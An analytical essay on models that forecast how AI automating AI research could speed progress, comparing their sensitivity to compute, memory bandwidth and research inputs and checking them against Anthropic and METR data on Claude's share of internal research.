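Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points to the index. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. It also sets the return to research at 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to double for every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

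The recent gain seems to have been smaller than 15 per cent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent would have meant roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. Total research effort also rises less than labour productivity, because research needs compute as well as labour.

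However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity rose to 1.2 times its original level over the first eight points and to 4 times its original level over the next eight, the recent gain would be 16 per cent per point, close to the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimated gain of 9. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, and efficiency growth has not risen to match, the return is lower and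 the threshold is higher.

Acceleration could also be brief if AI is good at improving only some algorithms. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by just under half, and further work on that process saves almost no more. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check results, so its research skills might improve quickly while abilities that are harder to test lag behind.

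### Why AI researchers must become both cheaper and more capable

Tadepalli tracks capability and efficiency separately, because a single index cannot represent a developer that has plenty of AI labour for some research tasks and none for others. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is its output per unit of inference compute, with higher quality counted as more output. People do the remaining tasks. Research tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in the main calculation.

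The table applies this formula to different amounts of AI labour. It shows research effort relative to what the human staff would achieve alone.

| AI labour, relative to the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 400 times | 5.7 | 147 | 395 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

A developer with unlimited AI labour that can do only half the tasks gets less than six times the research effort, because people remain the bottleneck on the other half. If its AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks but its chips provide only four times the labour of its staff, it gets five times the effort, the sum of human and AI labour. Raising the share of tasks further would only spread the same AI labour over more of them. Research can therefore keep accelerating on fixed chips only if both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount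 of AI labour the chips provide grow fast enough.

Efficiency passes the test if growth in output per unit of inference compute, divided by growth in research labour, is above 1, with both measured in logarithms. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. He uses the time people take on METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still have to do. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1. This result depends on real AI research tasks having the same pattern of lengths as METR's test suite, which nobody has checked against a full list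 of such tasks.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, and only the efficiency condition held in 7 per cent. He stresses that the 49 per cent is not a probability of acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. The more robust result is that the efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

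The model leaves out both experiment compute and training compute, and leaving out experiment compute probably makes the efficiency ratio too high. Developers' experiment compute grew along with their staff, so it accounts for some of the past efficiency gains. If labour and experiments have equal exponents and grew equally fast, the ratio with fixed experiment compute would be about 0.5 instead of 1.07. Experiments that need less compute would make up part of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by counting growth in experiment compute as part of the growth in research effort.

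### When AI pays for more hardware

In Davidson's 2023 framework and *GATE*, hardware grows because the extra output from AI funds more chips and more chip research. In Davidson's framework, AI systems also do part of the hardware research. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take four years to cover the 10,000-fold range between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. The feedback shortens this period, especially its later part, when AI does more of the research and there is more money to invest.

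These loops can turn fading progress into accelerating progress. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, a developer's progress accelerates if the strength of the software loop, added to the strength of the loops in which income buys compute and data, is above 1. Their estimate of 9 per cent per index point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6. If income bought only training compute, each extra index point would have to raise spending on it by about 6 per cent to add the remaining 0.4.

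A single successful developer might manage that. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, though investors pay for much of their spending and not all of the growth comes from better models. A developer can also outbid others for the available chips, which the industry as a whole cannot do. The loop through the whole economy looks much weaker so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the average respondent expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over three years.

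Hardware improvements take longer to have an effect than algorithmic improvements. Dean forecasts a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents and yearly output of 60 million at the end of 2027. If output stayed at that level and no chips were retired, the stock would reach 160 million by the end of 2028. The table compares three improvements that arrive at the start of that year.

| Improvement | World effective compute after one year, million H100-equivalents |
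|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Algorithms become twice as efficient | 320 |
| New chips become twice as fast | 220 |
| Factories make 50 per cent more chips | 190 |

Even these figures overstate the strength of the hardware loops, because they assume that AI's improvements reach the factories at once. Engineers have to test a new chip design, manufacturing it takes months, and new factories take years to build. If software progress accelerated for only a year, a developer that orders chips as far ahead as Anthropic does would receive almost none that year beyond those it had already ordered. Tadepalli holds hardware fixed because of these delays.

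But chips ordered earlier still arrive, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that holding compute fixed is conservative. If a developer's compute grew 3.4-fold in a year, as Dean forecasts, and the developer used the new chips to run both AI researchers and experiments, Davidson and Houlden's median exponents imply that software progress would be about twice as fast by the end of the year.

The loops through chip design and production matter more over several years, especially if software alone doesn't sustain an acceleration. The AI Futures Model leaves them out. In runs with inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its developers, superintelligence follows the automated coder within three years 43 per cent of the time. His overall estimate is higher, at 60 per cent, partly because he expects AI to speed up hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

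### How long it takes to train the next model

AI researchers don't benefit from a better training method until the developer has used it to train a model. Eth and Davidson name this delay and fixed compute for experiments as the two main obstacles to acceleration on fixed hardware. At Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed, software doubles more than ten times during a four-month training run, so the finished model would already be far behind the latest methods.

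A developer can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model better. To cut a run from four months to two weeks on the same chips, it needs about an eightfold gain in training efficiency, which it then cannot also use to improve capability. Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming that whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. In a typical accelerating case, the pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five.

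The rule hardly changed their results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57 per cent with the rule and 56 per cent without it, and for ten years it was 19 and 17 per cent. The rule slows both acceleration and deceleration, because a developer can allow longer training runs again when progress slows. However, it may deduct too little software progress for shorter training runs. By their own conversion, doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of software, so halving the length of training should use up two doublings instead of one.

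The rule also assumes that training can become shorter without limit. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish its attempts at a task before the developer can use them to improve it. At 230 tokens a second, an attempt that takes 10 million tokens lasts 12 hours. If training needed 200 rounds of such attempts, one after another, it would take 100 days however many chips the developer had. Starting new attempts before the old ones finish would save some of that time. Chips with more memory bandwidth would also help, because each copy of the model could generate tokens faster.

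Better scaffolding needs no retraining, and fine-tuning needs little. The leading company in AI 2027 avoids most of the retraining delay by continuing to train its 2026 model. This works as long as its researchers' best ideas can improve an existing model, but a fundamentally new architecture would usually need pre-training from scratch.

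## How far forecast dates move when the inputs change

A forecast date depends on guesses about hardware, staff, experiments and how hard it is to find new ideas. To learn which guesses matter, a modeller can change one input, rerun the model and see how far the date moves. Monte Carlo analysis instead draws all the inputs at random many times and gives a spread of dates. Davidson's 2023 framework came with both analyses. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 random draws and a test that changes one parameter at a time, which its developers call superficial.

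Thomas Kwa's model for METR, which is small enough to test with a calculator, forecasts when AI will have automated 99 per cent of AI research and development.

### Kwa's two equations

The first equation is a version of Jones's growth equation:

*growth rate of A = c × (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / A^β*

*A* is software efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, *c* is a constant and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so if AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people.

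The second equation says how *f* grows:

*f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × A / H)))*

Here C × A is effective compute, and H is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The curve is S-shaped and approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. The parameter *v* sets how steeply automation rises with effective compute. To go from 50 to 73 per cent, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v).

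| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Rate at which ideas get harder to find, *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Sum of the exponents on labour and compute, *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of that sum | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Human researchers | double each year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
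| Compute | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slows from 2 times in 2030 to 1.25 times in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. He draws each input that has a range at random, independently of the others. He gives the median date for 99 per cent automation as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

### A first estimate at constant growth rates

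This estimate uses the middle of each of Kwa's ranges and is not one he published. AI starts with 37.5 per cent of the tasks, and 1/*v* is 2.85. On this S-shaped curve, the natural logarithm of *f* / (1 − *f*) rises linearly with the natural logarithm of effective compute. Raising *f* from 37.5 to 99 per cent takes the logarithm of *f* / (1 − *f*) from −0.5 to 4.6, a rise of 5.1. Multiplying this by 2.85 gives a rise of about 14.5 in the logarithm of effective compute, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of about 2 million.

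Software that improves fivefold each year adds 1.61 units a year, and hardware that grows 2.6-fold each year adds 0.96. At the combined rate of 2.57 units a year, the 14.5 units take about 5.7 years, and AI reaches 99 per cent in autumn 2031.

If the developer loses half its chips on the first day but the rest of the fleet grows as fast as before, it loses 0.69 units, which it makes up in about three months. If instead its hardware grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it gains 1.87 units a year, and the forecast date is about two years later.

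### When software slows down with the hardware

The first estimate assumes that software improves fivefold each year regardless of the chip supply. In Kwa's first equation, however, having fewer chips also slows research. With the middle values, the exponent on compute is about 0.69, so a developer that loses half its chips initially does research at 62 per cent of its former pace.

Solving both equations step by step accounts for this effect. With the middle values and Kwa's forecasts of staff and hardware, AI reaches 99 per cent in early 2033, close to his published median. The other rows change only the hardware. All the dates are approximate.

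| Hardware | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| Kwa's forecast | early 2033 |
| Half as many chips throughout, with the same growth | early 2034 |
| Growth falls to 1.5 times a year in 2029 | early 2035 |
| Growth is 1.3 times a year from 2026 | 2044 |

Halving the stock now delays the forecast date by a year instead of three months. Cutting growth to a factor of 1.3 a year delays it by 11 years instead of two. With this slower growth, the developer has about a nineteenth of the chips by 2031 that it would have had under Kwa's forecast, and by 2036 its software improves by a factor of only about 1.5 a year.

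In both calculations, growth rates matter more than levels. Starting with half the chips puts a developer behind by a fixed amount, and growing its hardware half as fast each year adds that amount again every year. The best public estimates of today's chip count are accurate to about 20 or 30 per cent, and an error of that size therefore moves the date by only a few months. The third row is more likely than the last because its growth rate, 1.5 times a year, is roughly how fast the world's hardware stock would grow in 2030 if spending stopped rising.

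The same is true of forecasts that don't use hardware. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), notes that long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on constant errors in the measured horizon. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026 by the developers of the AI Futures Model, gives a simple forecast that makes this easy to check. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts one and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 when AI can replace a developer's coding staff.

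| Inputs | Time until automated coding |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Speed-up of 1.5 today instead of 2 | 26 months |
| Speed-up of 32 needed instead of 20 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 | 42 months |

Halving today's gain from AI, from 100 to 50 per cent, costs 5 months, or one doubling. Doubling the doubling time costs 21.

### The inputs that matter most in Kwa's model

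Kwa varied each parameter in turn while drawing the others at random. The date moved most with *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and with 1/*v*, the slowness of automation. If *β* is 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves to 2034. Slow automation alone pushes the median to 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6. At 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise AI's share of the tasks from half to 73 per cent.

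Changing labour's share of research output hardly moves the forecast date, although much of the debate about compute bottlenecks concerns how research depends on labour and compute. Kwa attributes the small effect to fast growth in both. In the run with middle values, the labour available for each remaining task and the stock of compute both roughly double every year between 2030 and 2032, so shifting weight between them leaves research output almost unchanged. This wouldn't hold if hardware were fixed, because all the growth in research effort would then have to come from labour.

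Kwa expects little difference between his Cobb-Douglas formula and a CES formula with a ceiling, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in his runs and the two formulas stay fairly close over that range. A developer of the AI Futures Model accepted this for Kwa's model but not for their own, in which AI eventually does all the coding and labour can grow much further. The results of a sensitivity test on one model may therefore not apply to another.

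This kind of test also doesn't show how much an input matters if the modeller never varies it. Kwa says the measurement of algorithmic progress is one of the two main uncertainties about dates, yet his model always starts with software efficiency growing 5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues use 3 times a year, and Anson Ho's estimate is 10. In the first estimate at constant rates, reaching 99 per cent automation takes 7.1 years with growth of 3 times a year and 4.5 years with growth of 10 times. That 2.6-year difference is about twice the effect of varying the share of tasks automated in January 2026 across its whole range.

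### Why the AI Futures Model gave a later date than AI 2027

With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the time-horizon version of the AI 2027 timelines model gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Model, a later model by the same forecasters, gave December 2031. They attribute the difference of nearly five years to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
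| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The largest shift in the forecast date comes from correcting two flaws in the older model that have little to do with hardware. The older model left out diminishing returns, so a lasting doubling of research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It also included large speed-ups from AI systems well short of the milestone, partly because of a bug. The two changes that involve hardware account for about two years, some of which comes from slower hiring.

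Figures like these depend on the order in which the modeller makes the changes, because each change alters the effect of the next. For example, if hardware growth in the first estimate with Kwa's inputs falls to 1.3 times a year and software growth falls to 3 times, the date becomes 5 years later. Hardware accounts for 2.1 of those years if the modeller changes it first, and 3.6 if the modeller changes software first. The breakdown therefore shows which changes mattered, but not how much each would have mattered alone.

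One parameter in the way the model uses time horizons moves the dates further than any hardware input. It determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before. According to METR, changing this parameter can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

Changing one input can offset much of the effect of changing another. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, removing the assumption that doublings of the time horizon get easier moved the forecast date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster recent doubling time of about four months brought the date back to 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure whether he could change only these two inputs, because a different trend would also change his view of what a given time horizon means.

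By August 2026 the model's developers had concluded that disagreement over this parameter could lead to "vastly different predictions". They now give the most weight to the trend in coding speed-ups instead, and also use a trend in AI companies' revenue. The same update added a simulation of the leading AI company's training run, partly to forecast the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The developers had not updated their forecasts of compute and staff since December 2025, although one of them had since come to expect higher spending on data centres.

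Experiment compute matters more after coding has been automated. The time from then to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves. But two of the inputs that describe the compute bottleneck can each stretch this period beyond six and a half years: how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour.

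### A slowdown in OpenAI's computing budget

A paper from November 2025 concentrates on compute growth alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that OpenAI's R&D compute and the time horizon of AI agents both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. If algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute, and training compute grows at the same pace, it follows that

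*future growth of the horizon = past growth of the horizon × future compute growth / past compute growth*

where growth means the yearly rise in logarithms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The paper bases future compute growth on OpenAI's spending forecast, as The Information reported it. Compute keeps growing at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, AI reaches a 50 per cent success rate on month-long human tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than it otherwise would. The delay is longer at 80 per cent because the tasks AI can complete that reliably are shorter when the slowdown starts, so more of the growth to month-long tasks happens at the slower rate.

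Whitfill and colleagues checked two of their assumptions. When they added a research staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They also checked whether the relationship between training compute and time horizon stays the same as models grow, as their forecast requires. To do this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a slight bend at the top. Including that bend in the forecast increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

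A small bend in the data from two model families affects that milestone more than the slowdown did in the main version. The paper treats the delay in the version without the bend as a lower bound if returns diminish.

The delay also depends on how close a milestone is when the slowdown begins. In the paper's trend, the horizon doubles every seven months, and month-long tasks are about six doublings away at publication. The horizon has since grown faster, doubling every 131 days in METR's data from 2023 onwards. Six doublings at that pace take a little over two years, so AI would reach the milestone around the start of 2028, when OpenAI's compute growth has hardly begun to slow. Most of the four-year delay would disappear, though the delays for longer tasks would remain.

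The paper assumes that only experiment compute limits progress, which rules out any acceleration from AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and consider their forecast valid only until such an acceleration begins. Kwa's model allows for AI labour, and hardware growth still has a large effect on his dates. Hardware growth matters in both models because both make software progress depend heavily on compute. The evidence on compute bottlenecks has not settled whether it does.

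### The curve that always reaches infinity

Changing the numbers in a model does not test its equations, and the best-known criticism of the AI 2027 forecast is mainly about the equations. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote it after going through the code of the timelines model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) focuses mostly on the curve that the forecasters used for time horizons in about 40 per cent of their runs.

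On this curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

*4.5 months / 0.1 = 45 months*

The horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. Lifland required a horizon of 10 years for a superhuman coder, which is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes if a year has 2,000 working hours. The table compares a start at 15 minutes with one at 15 nanoseconds, before any speed-up from AI research.

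| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 37 months | 6 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 45 months | 20 years |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, assuming today's AI is 60 billion times worse delays the milestone by only eight months. A Reddit user tried the same change in the forecasters' actual simulation, which mixes several curves. The most likely date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

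A sensitivity test on the starting horizon would have shown that the horizon was unimportant. Randomly sampling from all the listed ranges would have left out the 10 per cent, one of the parameters with the largest effects, because the forecasters had given no uncertainty range for it. Lifland added a range in a later version.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster. Fitting the curve properly would not have settled the matter either. titotal fitted it to METR's 11 data points and did the same with another curve that also has three adjustable parameters. Both matched the data closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that time. titotal then drew six curves that someone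 could defend with a plausible story about which data to ignore, and the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from within a year to never.

The forecasters' preferred method appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, but the simulation instead used each forecaster's own judgement of when AI would match the best human score.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in detail and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and agreed that a graph they had promoted did not represent their model. But they defended their approach, arguing that forecasters have to include important effects even without data on them, and may use judgement to adjust the results of a fit. They found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own. They said that without any built-in acceleration of the time horizon,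 the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much lower but still above 10 per cent. They called their model the "least bad" one available, though they later added that changes prompted by the critique might move their median significantly.

Leaving out an effect for lack of data amounts to assuming that it is zero, which is also a guess. But the critique shows that the choice of curve determined much of the result, which readers could not see from a single distribution of dates. Mixing curves in one simulation makes the effect of that choice even harder to see. If half of the runs follow a curve that reaches the milestone in 2028 and the other half follow one that reaches it in 2049, the median can fall in the 2030s, which neither curve predicts. A modeller does better to give a separate date for each curve and say how much weight each deserves.

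The same applies to Kwa's model, although its equations are more conservative. All his runs use the same S-shaped automation curve and a smooth compute forecast. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of AI reaching 99 per cent automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model's output implied.

### Inputs that vary together

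Kwa draws his parameters independently, which makes extreme dates rare. He says a date after 2036 needs both a high *β* and slow automation. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance. If they are independent, both occur 1 per cent of the time. If one mistake causes both, such as relying on a benchmark that makes AI look more capable than it is, the chance of both could be as high as 10 per cent. Late dates would then be much more likely, though the median would barely change.

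The same investors pay for compute and staff, so a funding shortage that slows chip purchases would probably slow hiring as well. For this reason, Whitfill and colleagues consider a 50 per cent cut in horizon growth plausible when compute growth halves, even though continued staff growth would reduce the cut to 45 per cent. A modeller can estimate the effect of a chip shortage by lowering only the compute forecast, but estimating the effect of an investment slump requires lowering the staff forecast too.

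The AI Futures Model includes some of these links. One is the assumption that AI's coding ability and research taste tend to improve at related speeds. As a result, runs with earlier dates tend to have faster acceleration. In 17 per cent of all runs, doublings of research speed get faster at least as quickly as in AI 2027's takeoff model. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35 per cent. Kokotajlo is not sure that the link between early dates and fast acceleration is right. He suggests that if automated coding arrives late, developers will have accumulated so many chips that the acceleration afterwards could be extremely fast.

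Past data can also rule out combinations of inputs that look reasonable one by one. Kwa used this argument against the setting that gives 2049. If AI had automated at most 20 per cent of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5 per cent a year later, automation was already rising too fast for such a late date. He thinks these guesses should move the date to before 2045. The developers he was addressing agreed with the logic but trusted the estimates of past automation less than he did.

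Agreement between methods can be misleading for the same reason. Kokotajlo was struck that his three ways of forecasting automated coding, from time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue, gave almost the same date in August 2026. He had guessed the inputs to all three without calculating the results first, but the developers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Because all three methods rely on one person's judgement, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

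Economists' models have the same problem. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe the parameter estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as "very loose". They regard the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in their model. Tadepalli's random draws instead pointed to the growth of efficiency, but his model leaves out training and experiment compute, so the draws could not have pointed to either.

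### What halving memory bandwidth would do

No published sensitivity test seems to vary memory bandwidth by itself. Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model have no separate input for it, and the number of AI researchers doesn't affect the result in Kwa's model anyway. We can still estimate the effect of bandwidth by combining Dean's forecast with the equations of those two models.

Suppose Dean's 4,000 inference chips had half the memory bandwidth but the same processing rate and memory capacity. If reading from memory sets the pace, each of the 300,000 copies slows from 230 to 115 tokens a second. The developer could instead keep the speed at 230 by spreading each group of copies over eight chips rather than four, but could then run only 150,000 copies. This ignores the extra delay from communication between more chips.

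If serial labour is proportional to speed and to the square root of the number of copies, halving the number of copies leaves 71 per cent of it, while halving their speed leaves 50 per cent. With experiment compute fixed and labour and compute weighted equally, experiment throughput falls by about 16 per cent when the number of copies is halved and about 30 per cent when speed is halved.

If research output stayed that much lower from 2026 onwards, Kwa's equations with middle values would give a delay of two to five months. In the same model, losing half of all chips causes a delay of about a year. The estimate of two to five months is too high for the period before AI does most of the research, because bandwidth affects only the AI's part of the labour.

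Bandwidth could also matter more if it affects how many chips an automated coder needs. If halving the bandwidth doubles that number, a system that would just have met the AI Futures Model's 5 per cent limit won't meet it until software becomes twice as efficient. At Kwa's rate of a fivefold improvement a year, that takes about five months.

The other effect comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose chips spend half their training and experiment time generating attempts at tasks, and memory bandwidth limits how fast they do this. Halving the bandwidth would then make training and experiments take 1.5 times as long, which is like losing a third of the chips. In Kwa's equations, this would delay the forecast date by about seven months, more than the loss of AI researchers would.

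The growth rate matters more than the level here too. In Epoch AI's figures, the capacity to run AI agents grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, while processing power grows by a factor of 2.6. If that gap lasted three years, the same amount of processing power would come with 5.5 times as many AI researchers as a forecast based on H100-equivalents would give. That would raise experiment throughput by about half and bring 99 per cent automation forward by up to five months.

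## Checking the models against measured research speed

Models of automated research predict how many AI agents a developer runs, what share of the research they do, how much faster the research goes and how quickly AI capabilities grow. Outsiders can now begin to check these predictions. Most of the recent figures come from Anthropic, which published an index in September 2026 of how much of its AI research its Claude models do. It also let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. METR published its report on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

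### Thirty thousand agents and 300,000 copies

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Dean forecast 300,000 copies for the leading company in early 2027, but that number counts copies that write without a break, while Anthropic's includes agents that may be waiting for a program or an experiment to finish. Anthropic's figure also leaves out its other platforms and is from about half a year earlier.

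Token output is a better basis for comparison. If all 30,000 agents wrote constantly at 45 tokens a second, about the public speed of Claude Opus 4.7, they would produce 1.35 million tokens a second, or 2 per cent of the 69 million in Dean's forecast. Anthropic may run its own agents faster than its public service, but they would have to run 50 times as fast to match Dean's total. Also, some of the agents work on safety, which took about 12 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development in one week in July.

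### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

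Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The index's nearest equivalent in Kwa's model is the share of research tasks that AI can do, but the index has risen much faster than his automation curve allows. Even at its steepest setting, the curve requires effective compute to grow about 200-fold to go from 1 to 26 per cent, while in his model effective compute grows less than fourfold in six months. Either automation rises far more steeply than Kwa assumes, or the index measures something else. The second is probably at least part of the answer, because a team can start handing over whole tasks that AI could already do piece by piece, which would move work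 from AL3 to AL4 without much change in AI's abilities.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Todd's date for nearly full automation is about five years earlier than Kwa's median for 99 per cent automation. However, people still have to supervise the tasks that Claude leads. If supervision takes a fifth of the time that a task used to take, Claude leading 26 per cent of the work frees only 21 per cent of the staff's time.

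### What staff report and how much code they merge

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether estimates of the current speed-up are right. Kokotajlo's simple model puts automated coding 21 months away if AI speeds up coding twofold today, as he estimates, but only four months away if the speed-up were already twelvefold.

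METR's other work gives reasons to discount such answers. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in its speed. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, and its own staff gave lower answers than other respondents. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

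A controlled trial would avoid self-reports but has become difficult to run. METR (2026) explains that many developers now refuse to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Those who expect to gain the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the trial underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

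Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. For illustration, if coding has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas formula for a researcher's output, eight times the code doubles that output. If half of the new code is padding, output rises only 1.6 times.

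More code also creates more review work. Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The AI Futures Model's formula for coding labour allows for this kind of bottleneck.

### Whether capabilities are accelerating

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a test that does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15, or 3.6 to 3.9 doublings a year. At 4.5 index points per doubling, the index should rise 16 to 18 points a year without any new help from AI. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the index would rise about 7 more points a year.

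Epoch AI's index of public models rose at a steady 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026. The simplest explanation is that AI had not yet accelerated progress, but the trend could also be steady because a growing contribution from AI offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. For example, if research effort has to triple each year to keep up with that difficulty, and staff and experiment compute together raise it only 2.5-fold, AI has to raise it by a further 20 per cent to keep progress steady. Distinguishing these explanations requires data on research inputs as well as the index.

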